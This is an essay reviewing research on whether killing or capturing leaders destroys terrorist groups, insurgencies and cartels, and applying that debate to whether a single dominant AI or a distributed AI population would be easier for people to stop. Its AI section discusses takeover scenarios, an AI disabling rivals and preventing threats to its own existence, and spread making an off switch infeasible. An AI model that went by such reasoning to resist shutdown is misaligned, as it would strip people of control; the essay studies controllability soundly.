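# Leadership Decapitation and the Resilience of Centralized and Networked Organizations

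## What leadership decapitation is and why structure might matter

Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing an organization's top leader or leaders, usually in the hope that the organization will collapse or weaken. Governments have tried it against terrorist groups, insurgencies, drug cartels and other states. In the best-known recent case, U.S. Navy commandos killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in a May 2011 raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Scholars disagree about whether the practice works, and much of the disagreement is about how the type of organization affects the result.

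Definitions of leadership decapitation differ mainly in how far down the ranks they go. The political scientist Jenna Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation*, counts arrests as well as killings but excludes failed attempts. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, writes of the "key leader or leaders" of a group. Tankel, in *No Silver Bullets*, the introduction to a roundtable on Jordan's book, includes "high-ranking leadership" in general. For example, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, the Islamic State's spokesman and head of its operations outside Iraq and Syria, died in an air strike in August 2016. His death counts as decapitation under Tankel's wording but not under a definition limited to the top leader.

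Killing ordinary members is not decapitation, even when the method is the same. Jordan notes that most American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level operatives, so a drone campaign is not necessarily a decapitation campaign. Armies also use a wider category, the high-value target. According to Hardy and Lushenko (2012), in *The High Value of Targeting*, US Army doctrine defines this as an asset that an enemy commander needs to complete a mission, so a courier or bomb-maker who leads no one could qualify.

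States can also go after a group's money, territory or public support, or negotiate with it, and they usually do several of these at once. Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the Islamic State who contributed to Tankel's roundtable, notes that only one of four lines of operation in the Pentagon's early plans after September 11 concerned attacks on terrorist groups. The others dealt with hardening targets, ending state sponsorship and freezing assets. Combining measures makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. The Islamic State lost many commanders and a good deal of Iraqi territory in the same years, but Jordan doubts that losing the commanders caused it to lose the territory.

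### Hierarchies, networks and rules that outlast a leader

Price argues that removing a terrorist group's leader works only if the leader matters to the group's success and a replacement is hard to find. Both conditions depend on how the group is built, and four terms describe the relevant differences in structure.

In a **hierarchy**, authority runs from a head through ranks to members. Part of al-Qaeda worked this way. Observers saw Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, who reportedly died in a drone strike in August 2011, as a key link between bin Laden and the lower ranks. In a **network**, members or cells have links to one another but no single chain of command. Price explains that terrorist cells often stay independent so that one captured cell cannot give away the whole group. Many organizations mix the two forms. Al-Qaeda, for example, had a head and a deputy but also affiliates with their own leaders.

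**Bureaucratization** is the growth of fixed offices, rules and records that let a group work whoever holds each post. It differs from hierarchy, which can consist of one man and the people who obey him. Jordan expects bureaucratized groups to withstand the sudden loss of a leader because they have already divided up the administrative work and written procedures for it. Price thinks the need for secrecy discourages bureaucratization, because the paperwork that helps a group run smoothly also helps the police understand it. Price's example is the Sinjar records, a set of al-Qaeda files discovered in Iraq in 2007.

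**Succession** is the process by which a group replaces a lost leader. Some leaders prevent it on purpose. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to take command because he feared a coup. Whiteside describes how the Islamic State, by contrast, attached legitimacy to the office rather than the person, to the point that in 2019 it announced a new caliph under an assumed name and kept his identity secret.

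### What leaders do in four kinds of organization

The evidence about removal comes from terrorist groups, insurgencies, cartels and states, and a leader does not do the same job in each.

Price argues that terrorist leaders are unusually hard to do without because their groups combine violence, secrecy and devotion to a cause. A leader who asks followers to risk death for an organization with no legal standing must rely on charisma rather than contracts or formal rank. Secrecy cuts members off from outside news, which can make the leader their only source of information. Members also need someone to explain the cause. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, combined Indian and Tibetan Buddhism with Christian apocalypticism and New Age medicine, a mixture that made little sense without its founder's explanation. Jordan thinks this last point applies only to some groups, because Islamist and separatist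 ideas often have deep roots in the surrounding community, where people do not need a particular leader to explain them.

Insurgent leaders have more to administer than terrorist leaders. Jordan, following the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, says that terrorist groups do not generally fight in the open as armed units, hold territory or govern a population. Insurgents do at least some of these things, so their leaders need field commanders and officials, who may be able to carry on without them. The line is blurry, though, and Jordan's own data include insurgencies that use terrorism, such as the Shining Path. Megan Stewart, another contributor to Tankel's roundtable, objects that the traits that supposedly help terrorist groups survive the removal of a leader are the same ones that identify them as insurgencies. If Stewart is right, comparing well-organized terrorist groups with badly organized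 ones partly means comparing insurgents with terrorists.

Drug cartels are also violent and secret, but they exist for profit, and Price reasons that the money draws a steady supply of candidates for the top job however dangerous it is. A successor needs managerial competence more than vision. Each cartel is also only one part of a larger trade. Pablo Escobar headed the Medellín cartel in Colombia but not the cocaine industry, and a government that wants less cocaine on its streets is concerned with the whole industry.

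In most states, the law determines who takes over, and ministries and armies continue under their own officers. Price cites research that explains American presidents' conduct more by the incentives and limits of the office than by personality, but he grants that uncertainty follows the assassination of a head of state. The attacker's aim also tends to differ, since a government that targets a foreign ruler usually wants a change of policy or a surrender rather than the end of the state. "Success" therefore means different things for the four kinds of organization, and applying a result from one kind to another requires an argument.

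### The argument from structure to AI

The same reasoning suggests a claim about artificial intelligence. **Unipolar AI** is a situation in which one AI system, or one set of copies acting as one, holds decisive power. A **distributed AI population** consists of many AI systems acting separately, with no common controller. It is tempting to think that people could stop the single system by striking its head, whereas the population would offer them no head to strike. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

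1. A centralized organization depends on its head.
2. The attacker can find and reach the head.
3. Once the head is gone the rest stops, because no successor takes over in time.
4. A unipolar AI is centralized in this sense.
5. A distributed AI population has no such head.

The conclusion is that a unipolar AI has a **single point of failure**, a component that can't be replaced in time and whose loss stops the whole system, and that a distributed population has none.

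The history of human organizations bears on the first three premises. Price's two conditions for successful removal closely match the claims that the organization depends on its head and that no successor arrives in time. Reaching the head is a separate problem and can take years. The United States took almost ten years after the September 11 attacks to reach bin Laden. How quickly a successor must appear depends on the organization. Ayman al-Zawahiri took over al-Qaeda in June 2011, the month after bin Laden's death, and a group that plans attacks over years can go that long without a leader. An AI system with a backup copy ready to start might have no gap between leaders.

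The argument needs to use "centralized" in one sense throughout, but the word could have either of two meanings, and each causes a problem. If it means that all orders come from one place, the first premise is a factual claim that may be false, since a hierarchy with good rules of succession can outlive any particular head. If it means "dependent on its head", the first premise is true by definition, but it becomes much harder to show that an AI with decisive power is centralized, because such a system might issue all the orders and still have no irreplaceable part.

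The premises are also not enough to support the part of the conclusion about distributed AI. A population of AI systems could lack a common controller but still run in the same few data centers or on the same underlying model. One intervention might then stop most of the population, even though it has no leader to remove.

### One AI or many

The idea of a single dominant power, or singleton, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

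Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the contrast with a world of several powers standard, and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites it for both the singleton and multipolar scenarios. In the singleton scenario, an AI improves itself until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In a multipolar scenario, no single AI or agent takes over. Critch (2021) explains in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that the matching term for an outcome with one superpower is "unipolar".

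Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent every threat to its existence, so a dominant AI that met this definition could not be stopped by an attack on its head. It may not have a head, since Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain many different independent agents, or arise from a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. He also doesn't think that outsiders could correct a bad singleton. When a single state goes wrong, other states can overtake it, intervene in it or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton would face none of these pressures. "All the eggs are in one basket," he writes, because he worries about a single failure that would harm all of humanity while the AI kept running.

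Other writers have also concluded that one dominant AI would be harder to deal with than many. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer, mainly because humans could find allies among the AIs, though they accept that people might die as bystanders in a war between AIs. Their simplest model covers two AIs, where the first attacks as soon as it can and the second tries to prepare a defense. If AT is the time an attack takes, DT the time a defense takes and LT the second AI's lag behind the first, the outcome is unipolar when

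AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 10, and the second AI starts 15 days after the first. Its defense is ready on day 25, so it survives. If it starts 60 days after the first, its defense isn't ready until day 70, which is 40 days too late. In this model, a unipolar AI has already disabled its closest rival, so one possible source of resistance is gone before anyone attempts decapitation. But the model deliberately leaves out human efforts to detect and disable dangerous systems, so it doesn't show whether those would work.

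*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) makes the related argument that where there are many AIs, the others can punish or even eliminate one that breaks the rules. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that a rogue AI among many could be contained and shut down if attack does not have a large advantage over defense and if enough of the other AIs are aligned, meaning that their goals fit human ones. The essay also raises the opposing worry that competition among many AIs would gradually favor those that devote nothing to human welfare.

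All of this concerns stopping one bad AI that has others around it. The case that many AIs are harder to stop looks better when the goal is to stop the whole population. Critch compares some processes to a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one walker is distracted, no matter who is in front. If competition drives many automated companies in a harmful direction, shutting down individual AI systems or companies may not change that direction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how far AI could spread before an "Off Switch" became infeasible. The question presupposes that spread can make stopping harder.

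Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch helps only if people notice the danger in time and the danger has a specific location. Stopping one instance of a system, they add, stops other instances only if those depend on it. They do not treat distributed systems as inherently uncontrollable.

It is also unclear how independent nominally separate AIs would be. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that these agents could form group agents as people form corporations. A patchwork organized like a company might well have a head, even if no single system in it was dominant, but one whose members only traded with each other probably would not.

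## The case that removing leaders shortens a group's life

Most scholars who had written on decapitation before 2012 thought it useless or even harmful. That year, one issue of *International Security* published two articles that reached the opposite conclusion. Bryan Price, then a US Army major, measured how long terrorist groups last. He follows groups over their whole lives but has trouble showing that losing a leader caused them to end. Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), studied how wars against insurgents end. His evidence of causation is stronger, but his main results cover only the year of the attack.

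### Price's theory of why terrorist leaders matter

Several earlier researchers had concluded that killing leaders fails against states, insurgencies and drug cartels. Research on companies had also found that chief executives affect performance less than people expected. Price therefore has to explain why terrorist groups would be different.

He first argues that the reasons leaders have a weak effect in companies do not apply to terrorist groups. Companies tend to pick similar people for the top job, so it is hard to see what difference any one of them makes. Terrorist leaders vary much more, from college professors to the twelve-year-old twins who, according to legend, founded a group called God's Army in Myanmar. A chief executive also works under a board, while a terrorist leader answers to nobody unless a state sponsors the group. Markets and regulations determine much of what happens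 to a company. A terrorist group already ignores the law, so its leader has more freedom to decide how it is organized and how often it attacks.

Violence, secrecy and devotion to a cause, the three traits that Price singles out, also make succession harder. People who face danger together become close-knit, and research on succession suggests that a change of leader unsettles close-knit organizations most. Secrecy makes leaders suspicious of their own members, and a leader who fears his followers has little reason to train a successor. Abu Nidal, who headed the militant organization named after him, ordered the murder of 170 followers in one night because he thought they were traitors.

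Price calls groups devoted to a cause "values-based" and explains why they are hard to lead using a distinction from the leadership scholar James MacGregor Burns. A transactional leader trades one thing for another, such as wages for work, while a transformational leader changes what followers believe and persuades them to make sacrifices. Price thinks that terrorist groups need transformational leaders and that few possible successors have the talent. His example is the Red Army Faction in West Germany, where a second generation tried to take over after the arrest of its leader, Andreas Baader. They may have been better managers than Baader, but they lacked his ideological standing, and rivalries divided the group.

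The theory depends on the combination of traits. In International Security's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a summary for policymakers, Price grants that any one trait alone would probably not make removing a leader crippling. Cartels, which have no cause to hold them together, fit this view. A leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection concluded that removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade.

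Price's statistics cannot really test this theory because, by his account, every group in his data is violent, clandestine and values-based. A proper test would need cartels or companies in the same dataset for comparison. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objects on similar grounds that the theory can't explain why some terrorist groups survive. Logan, Crayne and colleagues (2025), in *Older and Wiser*, studied 120 leaders of 77 terrorist groups and found that groups attack more often as their leader's time in charge grows. That fits Price's view that leaders matter, but Logan and colleagues think terrorist leadership may work much as it does in ordinary firms, which would weaken his contrast between terrorist groups and companies.

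### How a survival model works

Price used a survival model to test whether losing a leader shortens a group's life. Medical researchers commonly use such models to test whether a treatment affects how long patients live.

Comparing average lifespans would run into two problems. First, many groups were still active in 2008, when Price's data end, so he knew how long they had lasted so far but not how long they would last in all. Leaving them out would make terrorist groups look shorter-lived than they are. Second, groups lose their leaders at different ages. If a group loses its leader in its twelfth year, a fair comparison has to account for the eleven years it survived before that.

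The Cox model, the version Price chose, deals with both problems. It works with the hazard rate, which is the rate at which groups end at a given age, counting only those that have lasted that long. For group *i* at age *t*, the hazard is

h<sub>i</sub>(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp(βx<sub>i</sub>).

Here h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the baseline hazard, which all groups share, x<sub>i</sub> stands for the group's circumstances, such as whether it has lost a leader, and β for how much each circumstance matters. The baseline cancels out when one compares two groups of the same age, leaving exp(β), the **hazard ratio**. This is the rate at which surviving groups end when some condition holds, divided by the rate when it does not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 0.5 for groups with allies, to use Price's example, would mean that having an ally halves the rate at which groups end.

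The calculation compares each group that ended with all the groups still active at the same age. If the groups that ended were more likely to have lost a leader, the hazard ratio is above 1. A group still active in 2008 is included in every comparison up to its age in that year.

Suppose that groups have a 4% chance of ending each year, and that losing a leader quadruples this to 16%. After five years, about 82% of the groups that kept their leaders would still be active, compared with about 42% of those that lost them. So many groups can survive for years after losing a leader, even when the hazard ratio is large.

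### What Price found

Price collected data on 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. Each group had either made at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or appeared on a major power's list of terrorist organizations. He dated each group's start from its first attack. He counted a group as finished once it had gone two years without a violent attack, and dated its end to the year of its last attack. He measured lifespans rather than counting attacks because the attack records are poor. In the Global Terrorism Database, one of the most widely used sources, 36% of attacks have no known perpetrator.

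The data include 204 cases in which a state or someone else killed or captured a group's top leader or leaders, and 95 other leadership changes, such as resignations, expulsions and natural deaths. The simplest measure is the share of groups that had ended by 2008. The following counts come from Price's table, with percentages added.

| Estimated members | Ended, of groups with a leader killed or captured | Ended, of other groups |
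|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All groups | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

The table shows that 137 groups had ended (93 plus 44), but Price writes that 131 had ended and 76 were still active. Those are also the numbers of groups that had and had not lost a leader, so he may have copied the wrong pair of figures. The number of religious groups that had ended also differs, from 19 in the text to 21 in the table, so he may instead have used two versions of the data. The discrepancy is too small to reverse the comparison. If only 131 groups had ended and the six extra in the table were all groups that had lost leaders, then 66% of the groups that lost leaders had ended, compared with 58% of the others.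 If all six were groups that had not lost leaders, the shares would be 71% and 50%.

The Cox model gives a much larger difference than the raw shares. Price ran it under three assumptions about how long losing a leader affects a group: for the rest of its life, for two years, or only for the year of the loss. Depending on the assumption, groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than groups that did not, though the effect weakened as groups aged.

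These ratios differ from the raw shares because they account for timing. A group might fight for twelve years, lose its leader and stop a year later. The table counts it only as a group that lost a leader and ended. The Cox model counts the first twelve years as survival without a removal and only the last year as time after one. Groups that last longer also have more chances to lose a leader, which makes the groups in the "lost a leader" column look hardier than they are.

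Price's controls included the group's allies, rivals, size and ideology, and the wealth and political system of the state it fought. Groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end and groups with rivals 39% less likely, while groups fighting richer states ended sooner. He found no effect of group structure, but his only measure of it was whether a group had one leader or several. The results for religious groups are the closest his data come to a test of his theory. These groups were normally harder to end than nationalist ones, but after losing a leader they were almost five times more likely to end. Price attributes this to religious leaders' role in interpreting the group's goals.

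Group size made no statistically significant difference to durability, but this evidence is too weak to support Price's conclusion that small groups are as durable as large ones. In his table, groups with fewer than 100 members ended more often than groups with 100 to 10,000, whether or not they had lost a leader. The largest category has only 20 groups, so the model might well miss a real difference there.

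Killing the leader, capturing him, and capturing and then killing him all raised the rate at which groups ended. The method that appeared most effective varied with the model's assumptions, and the differences among the three were never statistically significant.

### Did losing the leader cause the ending?

Bad management may cause a group both to lose its leader and to collapse afterward. In that case, killing or capturing the leader would predict the collapse without causing it.

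Price addresses this by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since governments did not cause those deaths and a failing group is presumably no more likely than a healthy one to suffer them. Groups that lost a leader this way were about 2.5 times more likely to end than groups that did not. Price considers the result impressive because some of these leaders had been ill for a long time, which gave their groups a chance to prepare.

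The evidence from natural deaths helps Price's case only a little. He has at most 16 such deaths, and none of the groups ended in the same year as the death. The p-value was 0.07, which means that a difference this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if natural deaths had no effect. Researchers usually ask for 5% or less. The estimate is also smaller than those for killing and capture. That could be because groups had time to prepare for a natural death, or because the estimates for killing and capture partly reflect the weakness of the groups whose leaders were killed or captured.

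Groups were also more likely to end when they lost a leader in other ways. In the year of the change, a group was about 7.2 times more likely to end if its leader had been killed or captured, 5.8 times if the group had expelled him, and 4.7 times if he had resigned. The differences between these estimates were not statistically significant. Price infers that any change of leader endangers a terrorist group, and that governments could get similar results by encouraging splits. But members may expel a leader, or a leader may resign, because the group is already falling apart.

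Even at face value, the results show a higher risk of a group ending, not a quick collapse. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Price argues that a two-year deadline is too strict a test, and compares decapitation to chemotherapy, which can be unpleasant at first and still work in the long run. A longer deadline may be reasonable for counterterrorism, but the argument about AI in the first section depends on a faster effect, with the rest of the system stopping before a successor can take over.

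### Johnston's comparison of hits and misses

Johnston used a different design to try to establish cause. Governments tend to target insurgent leaders at turning points, when the government is close to winning or afraid of losing. If campaigns in which a leader died turn out differently from others, the cause could be the death or the way the war was already going. Choosing at random which leaders die would separate these explanations, but researchers cannot do that.

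Johnston therefore compared only campaigns in which a government had tried to kill or capture the leader. If luck decided which attempts succeeded, the campaigns with successful attempts and those with failed ones should be alike on average except for the loss of the leader, and any difference in what followed should be due to that loss. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had already used this approach, called a natural experiment, to study assassinations of national leaders.

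Luck decided some cases. In 1916, agents sent by the American general John Pershing got into the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee. Villa drank at least half the cup but became only slightly ill. During the first Chechen war, Russian agents hid explosives in the car due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev. His schedule changed shortly before the trip, and he went with another driver.

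Johnston studied 90 campaigns against guerrillas, which began between 1974 and 2003 according to an earlier version of the article, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (Johnston 2010). He searched English-language news reports for attempts on the top leaders and checked each one against a second source. He kept only successes and near misses. He excluded rumored plots, and he also excluded raids on camps that the leader had left well beforehand, because that leader had probably been warned and so had not escaped by luck.

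This left 118 attempts, of which 46, or 39%, succeeded. Johnston's breakdown by method adds up to 120, although the printed total is 119, but this error has no visible effect on the results. The successes range from the death of a Western Saharan leader in 1976 to that of Velupillai Prabhakaran, the head of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, in 2009. The GIA, an Algerian group, appears five times because it lost leaders in 1992, 1993, 2002 and twice in 1994. Any effect Johnston finds is an average over cases like these as well as quick collapses.

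### How close success came to chance

The design fails if governments hit their targets more often in wars that they were going to win anyway. Johnston tested for this by comparing conditions in the year before each attempt: the country's level of democracy, wealth, population and army size, the height of the terrain, and the distance from the capital to the fighting. None of the differences between successful and failed attempts was statistically significant at the 5% level. Population came closest, with a p-value of 0.07, and the countries that succeeded tended to have more people. The other p-values ranged from 0.41 to 0.95.

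In the earlier paper, he also found that all these conditions together did not significantly predict success, with p-values between 0.19 and 0.46 for the combined test. Population and distance were each significant in only one version of the analysis.

Success rates varied by method. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64% of the time, shootings 44%, combat operations 32% and bombings 29%. A government that can raid a camp may also be in a stronger position than one that has to plant a bomb. When Johnston in effect compared raids with raids and bombings with bombings, his results hardly changed.

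A more serious worry is that Johnston could not measure how well informed the government was or how the war was going at the time, and the conditions in his tests are only weak evidence of either. A movement full of informers would be easier both to decapitate and to defeat, and Johnston notes that governments sometimes find a leader through information from people inside the movement. His tests do not rule out the influence of good intelligence, although the accidents of Villa's coffee and Dudayev's schedule make luck a plausible explanation for many near misses.

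### What happened after hits and misses

Leaving out the adjustments, Johnston's main equation is

Y = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × SUCCESS + ε.

Y is 1 if the campaign ended that year and 0 otherwise, SUCCESS is 1 if the government removed the leader and 0 if he got away, and ε covers the other influences on whether the campaign ended. The coefficient of interest, β<sub>1</sub>, is the difference in the chance of an ending between successful and failed attempts. It is a causal effect only if SUCCESS is unrelated to the influences in ε, which is why the evidence about luck matters.

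Removing the leader raised the chance that the campaign ended that year by about 27 percentage points and the chance of a government victory by about 32 points. Both estimates were significant at the 1% level and changed by only a couple of points when Johnston adjusted for the method of attack and the region. In an average year of an average campaign, the chance of an ending was about 9% and the chance of a government victory about 5%. Government victories rose at least as much as endings did, so the extra endings seem to have been almost entirely government victories rather than settlements or rebel victories.

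The gap between successful and failed attempts could exist because successes help the government or because failures hurt it, for instance by angering civilians and winning the insurgents new recruits. To separate the two, Johnston added years with no attempt. He used a country's characteristics to estimate how likely an attempt was in each year, then compared years with similar likelihoods. Success was still associated with a rise of about 28 percentage points in the chance that the conflict ended and 29 in the chance that the government won. Failed attempts were associated with a fall of 1 to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Johnston treats this analysis as more speculative than the main result because it relies on the years being comparable in ways he could observe.

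The evidence on violence is weaker. Deaths and insurgent attacks both fell after successful removals compared with failed ones, but the drop was statistically significant only after Johnston adjusted for region and method. Without those adjustments, the estimate for attacks was a slight increase. In the 2010 paper, he called the evidence on attacks inconclusive.

Johnston also disagrees with Price about capture. Killing the leader raised the chance of a government victory by about 37 percentage points, while capturing him raised it by about 7, which was not statistically significant. But Johnston classed only 25 attempts as nonlethal, a classification he had to infer from the type of operation. The 1992 capture of Abimael Guzmán in Peru, one of the best-known captures, badly damaged the Shining Path.

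Communist, secessionist and Islamist insurgencies did not differ significantly from others in how they responded to losing a leader, although the Islamist result rests on only ten removals. Johnston's finding of a large effect among insurgencies complicates Price's theory that terrorist groups differ from other organizations, including insurgencies, because their leaders are unusually hard to replace. Either insurgencies share enough of the traits Price describes to be vulnerable too, or those traits matter less than he thinks.

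Another difference is that Price records the end of a group, whereas Johnston records the end of a campaign. An armed movement can survive the end of its campaign by making peace or becoming a political party.

Johnston repeatedly cautions that decapitation is no silver bullet. Its effect of around 30 percentage points means that most removals did not cause a government victory that year. In International Security's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, his summary for policymakers, he advises using decapitation as part of a larger strategy. That advice is sensible, but his statistics do not test it because they do not measure what else a government was doing to win the war.

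## The case that established groups survive the loss of a leader

Jenna Jordan has made the fullest case against Price's and Johnston's optimism, in articles published in 2009 and 2014 and a book in 2019. She argues that losing a leader can destroy small, young groups, but that the groups governments worry about most, such as al-Qaeda and Hamas, are too well established to be destroyed this way.

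### The 2009 study

For *When Heads Roll*, published in *Security Studies*, Jordan collected 298 incidents in which one of 96 terrorist groups lost a leader to death or arrest between 1945 and 2004. Unlike Price, she included leaders one step below the top. She counted an incident as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, according to *Rethinking the rolling heads* in University of Chicago Magazine. This was true of 17% of the incidents.

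The rate depended heavily on the group's size, age and type. The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) gives these figures:

| Kind of group | Collapsed after losing a leader |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 members | 54% |
| More than 10,000 members | 9% |
| Less than 10 years old | Nearly a third |
| 40 years old or more | None |
| Ideological | A third |
| Religious | Less than 5% |

"Ideological" here means devoted to a political doctrine such as Marxism. The results for separatist groups were inconclusive. The figure for religious groups is hard to reconcile with Price's finding that religious groups were almost five times more likely than nationalist groups to end after losing a leader.

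Low rates of collapse among old groups don't prove that decapitation is useless against them. A group that has lasted 40 years has shown that it is hard to destroy, so it might be unlikely to collapse in any given year whether or not it loses a leader. To measure the effect of decapitation, researchers need to compare old groups that lost a leader with similar groups that kept theirs.

Jordan found a higher rate of collapse, 70%, among groups that never lost a leader to death or arrest than among groups that did. The difference was especially large for larger, older and religious groups. She concluded that decapitation often prolongs a group's life, and that even the groups that collapsed after losing a leader would probably have collapsed sooner if governments had left their leaders alone.

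The 70% is a share of groups and the 17% is a share of incidents, so the two can't be compared directly. The 96 groups lost an average of about three leaders each. A group that survived four losses and collapsed after the fifth would count as four failures and one success by incident, but as one collapse by group. Seventeen percent of 298 is about 51 incidents. If each of these ended a different group, about 53% of the 96 groups collapsed soon after losing a leader, compared with the 70%. The remaining gap still favors Jordan but, like Price's raw shares, it doesn't adjust for how long each group had in which to lose a leader.

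Jordan also examined whether losing leaders weakened three organizations without destroying them. It barely changed how much harm the Marxist FARC could do in Colombia. Attacks by Hamas and the Basque separatist group ETA became more frequent or deadlier afterward. All three groups were large and long-lived, so they don't show how a weaker group would react.

### Why some groups recover

Jordan (2014), in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, explains these differences with a theory of "organizational resilience," in which a group's ability to survive depends on its bureaucratization and the support of the community where it operates.

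Bureaucracy helps a group survive the loss of its leader mainly by making the leader easier to replace. As a group grows and ages, it tends to create administrative offices and ranks of authority. When the leader dies, members already have a procedure for choosing the next one, and the lower ranks include people who have run part of the organization. Everyone else can keep following established procedures until a successor takes over.

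In reviewing Price's work, Jordan drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished a leader's charismatic authority from authority based on tradition or legal office. Charisma can become "routinized", meaning that followers come to obey the office or the rules as they once obeyed the person. Jordan objected that Price treats terrorist groups as if they all still depended on charisma. A group that has routinized its leadership has norms for recruiting members and regular ways of raising money, so it can stay staffed and funded without a charismatic leader.

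Price objected that keeping records is too dangerous for secret organizations. Jordan agrees that it is dangerous, but points out that al-Qaeda in Iraq developed bureaucratic traits anyway. These traits can make a group more efficient and persuade local people that it is a legitimate authority.

Communal support provides a group with money and recruits, and the sympathizers who supply them are still there after the leader has gone. *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* predicts that religious and separatist groups have more of this support than others, which would explain why religious groups did so well in the 2009 figures. A group that can still pay and replace its members can presumably get through a few months of confusion at the top, while one that barely has enough to operate may not.

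Succession rules and supporters make a group resilient in different ways. Without rules to settle who takes over, even a group with many supporters might split between rival successors. Supporters provide new members, so a group that had good rules but no supporters would slowly shrink.

This theory implies that a strict hierarchy can survive the loss of its leader better than a loose band of followers can. That counts against the first premise of the argument about AI, which is that a centralized organization depends on its leader.

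The 2009 results can't test the theory, because Jordan developed it to explain them. They also measure the two causes only indirectly, through size, age and type. In the spring of 2010, Iraqi and American forces killed two leaders of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and the *New York Times* reporter Steven Lee Myers used Jordan's findings to suggest that the killings might work, because the branch was only seven years old and shrinking. Four years later it declared a caliphate. This supports the theory, since the branch had bureaucratic traits that favored survival, but it casts doubt on using age to apply the theory.

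### The larger dataset and the role of ideology

Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, uses a much larger set of cases. *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable on the book, gives the total as over 1,000 incidents against 180 groups. In an article for The Cipher Brief before the book came out, Jordan gave figures of 290 groups and nearly 1,300 incidents between 1970 and 2016. The 290 may include some groups that never lost a leader, since the book compares groups that did with groups that didn't.

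Overall, Jordan found that targeting leaders did not make groups more likely to end, shorten their lives or reduce how often they attacked. This is more cautious than the 2009 result, in which groups that lost leaders seemed to last longer than the rest. As before, large, religious and separatist groups tended to keep operating after they lost leaders, and so did Islamist groups, which she also examined separately. The most active organizations became more active after decapitation, but this is weak evidence that decapitation emboldened them. Governments have most reason to target leaders when a group's attacks are increasing, so some of the later rise could be that trend continuing.

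According to Jordan, removing the top leader was more likely to stop a group's activity than removing someone else in the upper ranks. Her overall averages combine the two, so they understate the effect of losing the top leader. Groups based in countries with larger populations were also more likely to withstand the loss of a leader.

The book adds ideology as a third source of resilience, because religious and separatist beliefs usually come from the surrounding community rather than from one leader. The doctrine of a small Marxist cell is more likely to be the work of its founder, and may lose its influence when the founder is gone. In practice, ideology is difficult to separate from communal support, since communities tend to help groups whose beliefs they already share.

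The attack counts are the weakest part of the book's evidence. Craig Whiteside, writing in the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, objects to the figures for al-Qaeda in Iraq, which Jordan took from the Global Terrorism Database: 68 attacks in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. In late 2006 the US military was close to giving up Anbar province to the group, and a group making five attacks a year seems unlikely to have brought that about. Whiteside's own collection has 1,104 media statements from the group in 2006 and 932 in 2007, and more than 90% of them claimed at least one attack.

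The error affects the direction of the trend as well as its size. An American air strike killed the group's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006. In Jordan's figures, attacks rose eightfold from 2006 to 2007, as one would expect if killing a leader backfires, but the number of statements fell by about 16%. Statements are only a rough measure of attacks, and many other things were happening in the Iraq war, so the fall doesn't show that killing Zarqawi worked. Whiteside thinks better data would have strengthened Jordan's thesis, because the group survived and later became the Islamic State.

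### Hamas, the Shining Path and al-Qaeda

In the book's case studies, Jordan tries to observe bureaucracy and support directly. One follows Israel's attempts to kill or capture Hamas leaders from 1988 to 2014. Hamas had a bureaucratic hierarchy, provided social services and combined religious with separatist aims, and Palestinian support for it grew over the period. Jordan argues that Israel's campaign was counterproductive because it increased sympathy for Hamas at home and abroad. But support could have risen for other reasons. Hamas also had all three sources of resilience, so its survival doesn't show which of them mattered. The study ends nine years before the war that began in 2023.

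The Shining Path is a better test because its organization changed over time. When Peruvian police arrested Abimael Guzmán in 1992, it had a structured chain of authority and considerable local support. Its ideology was Guzmán's own version of Marxism, but Jordan argues that the organization had absorbed it so thoroughly that it no longer depended on him. She concludes that the group withstood his capture. By the time the authorities arrested his successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999, the group was more vulnerable because it had lost many members, much of its bureaucratic structure and some of its support.

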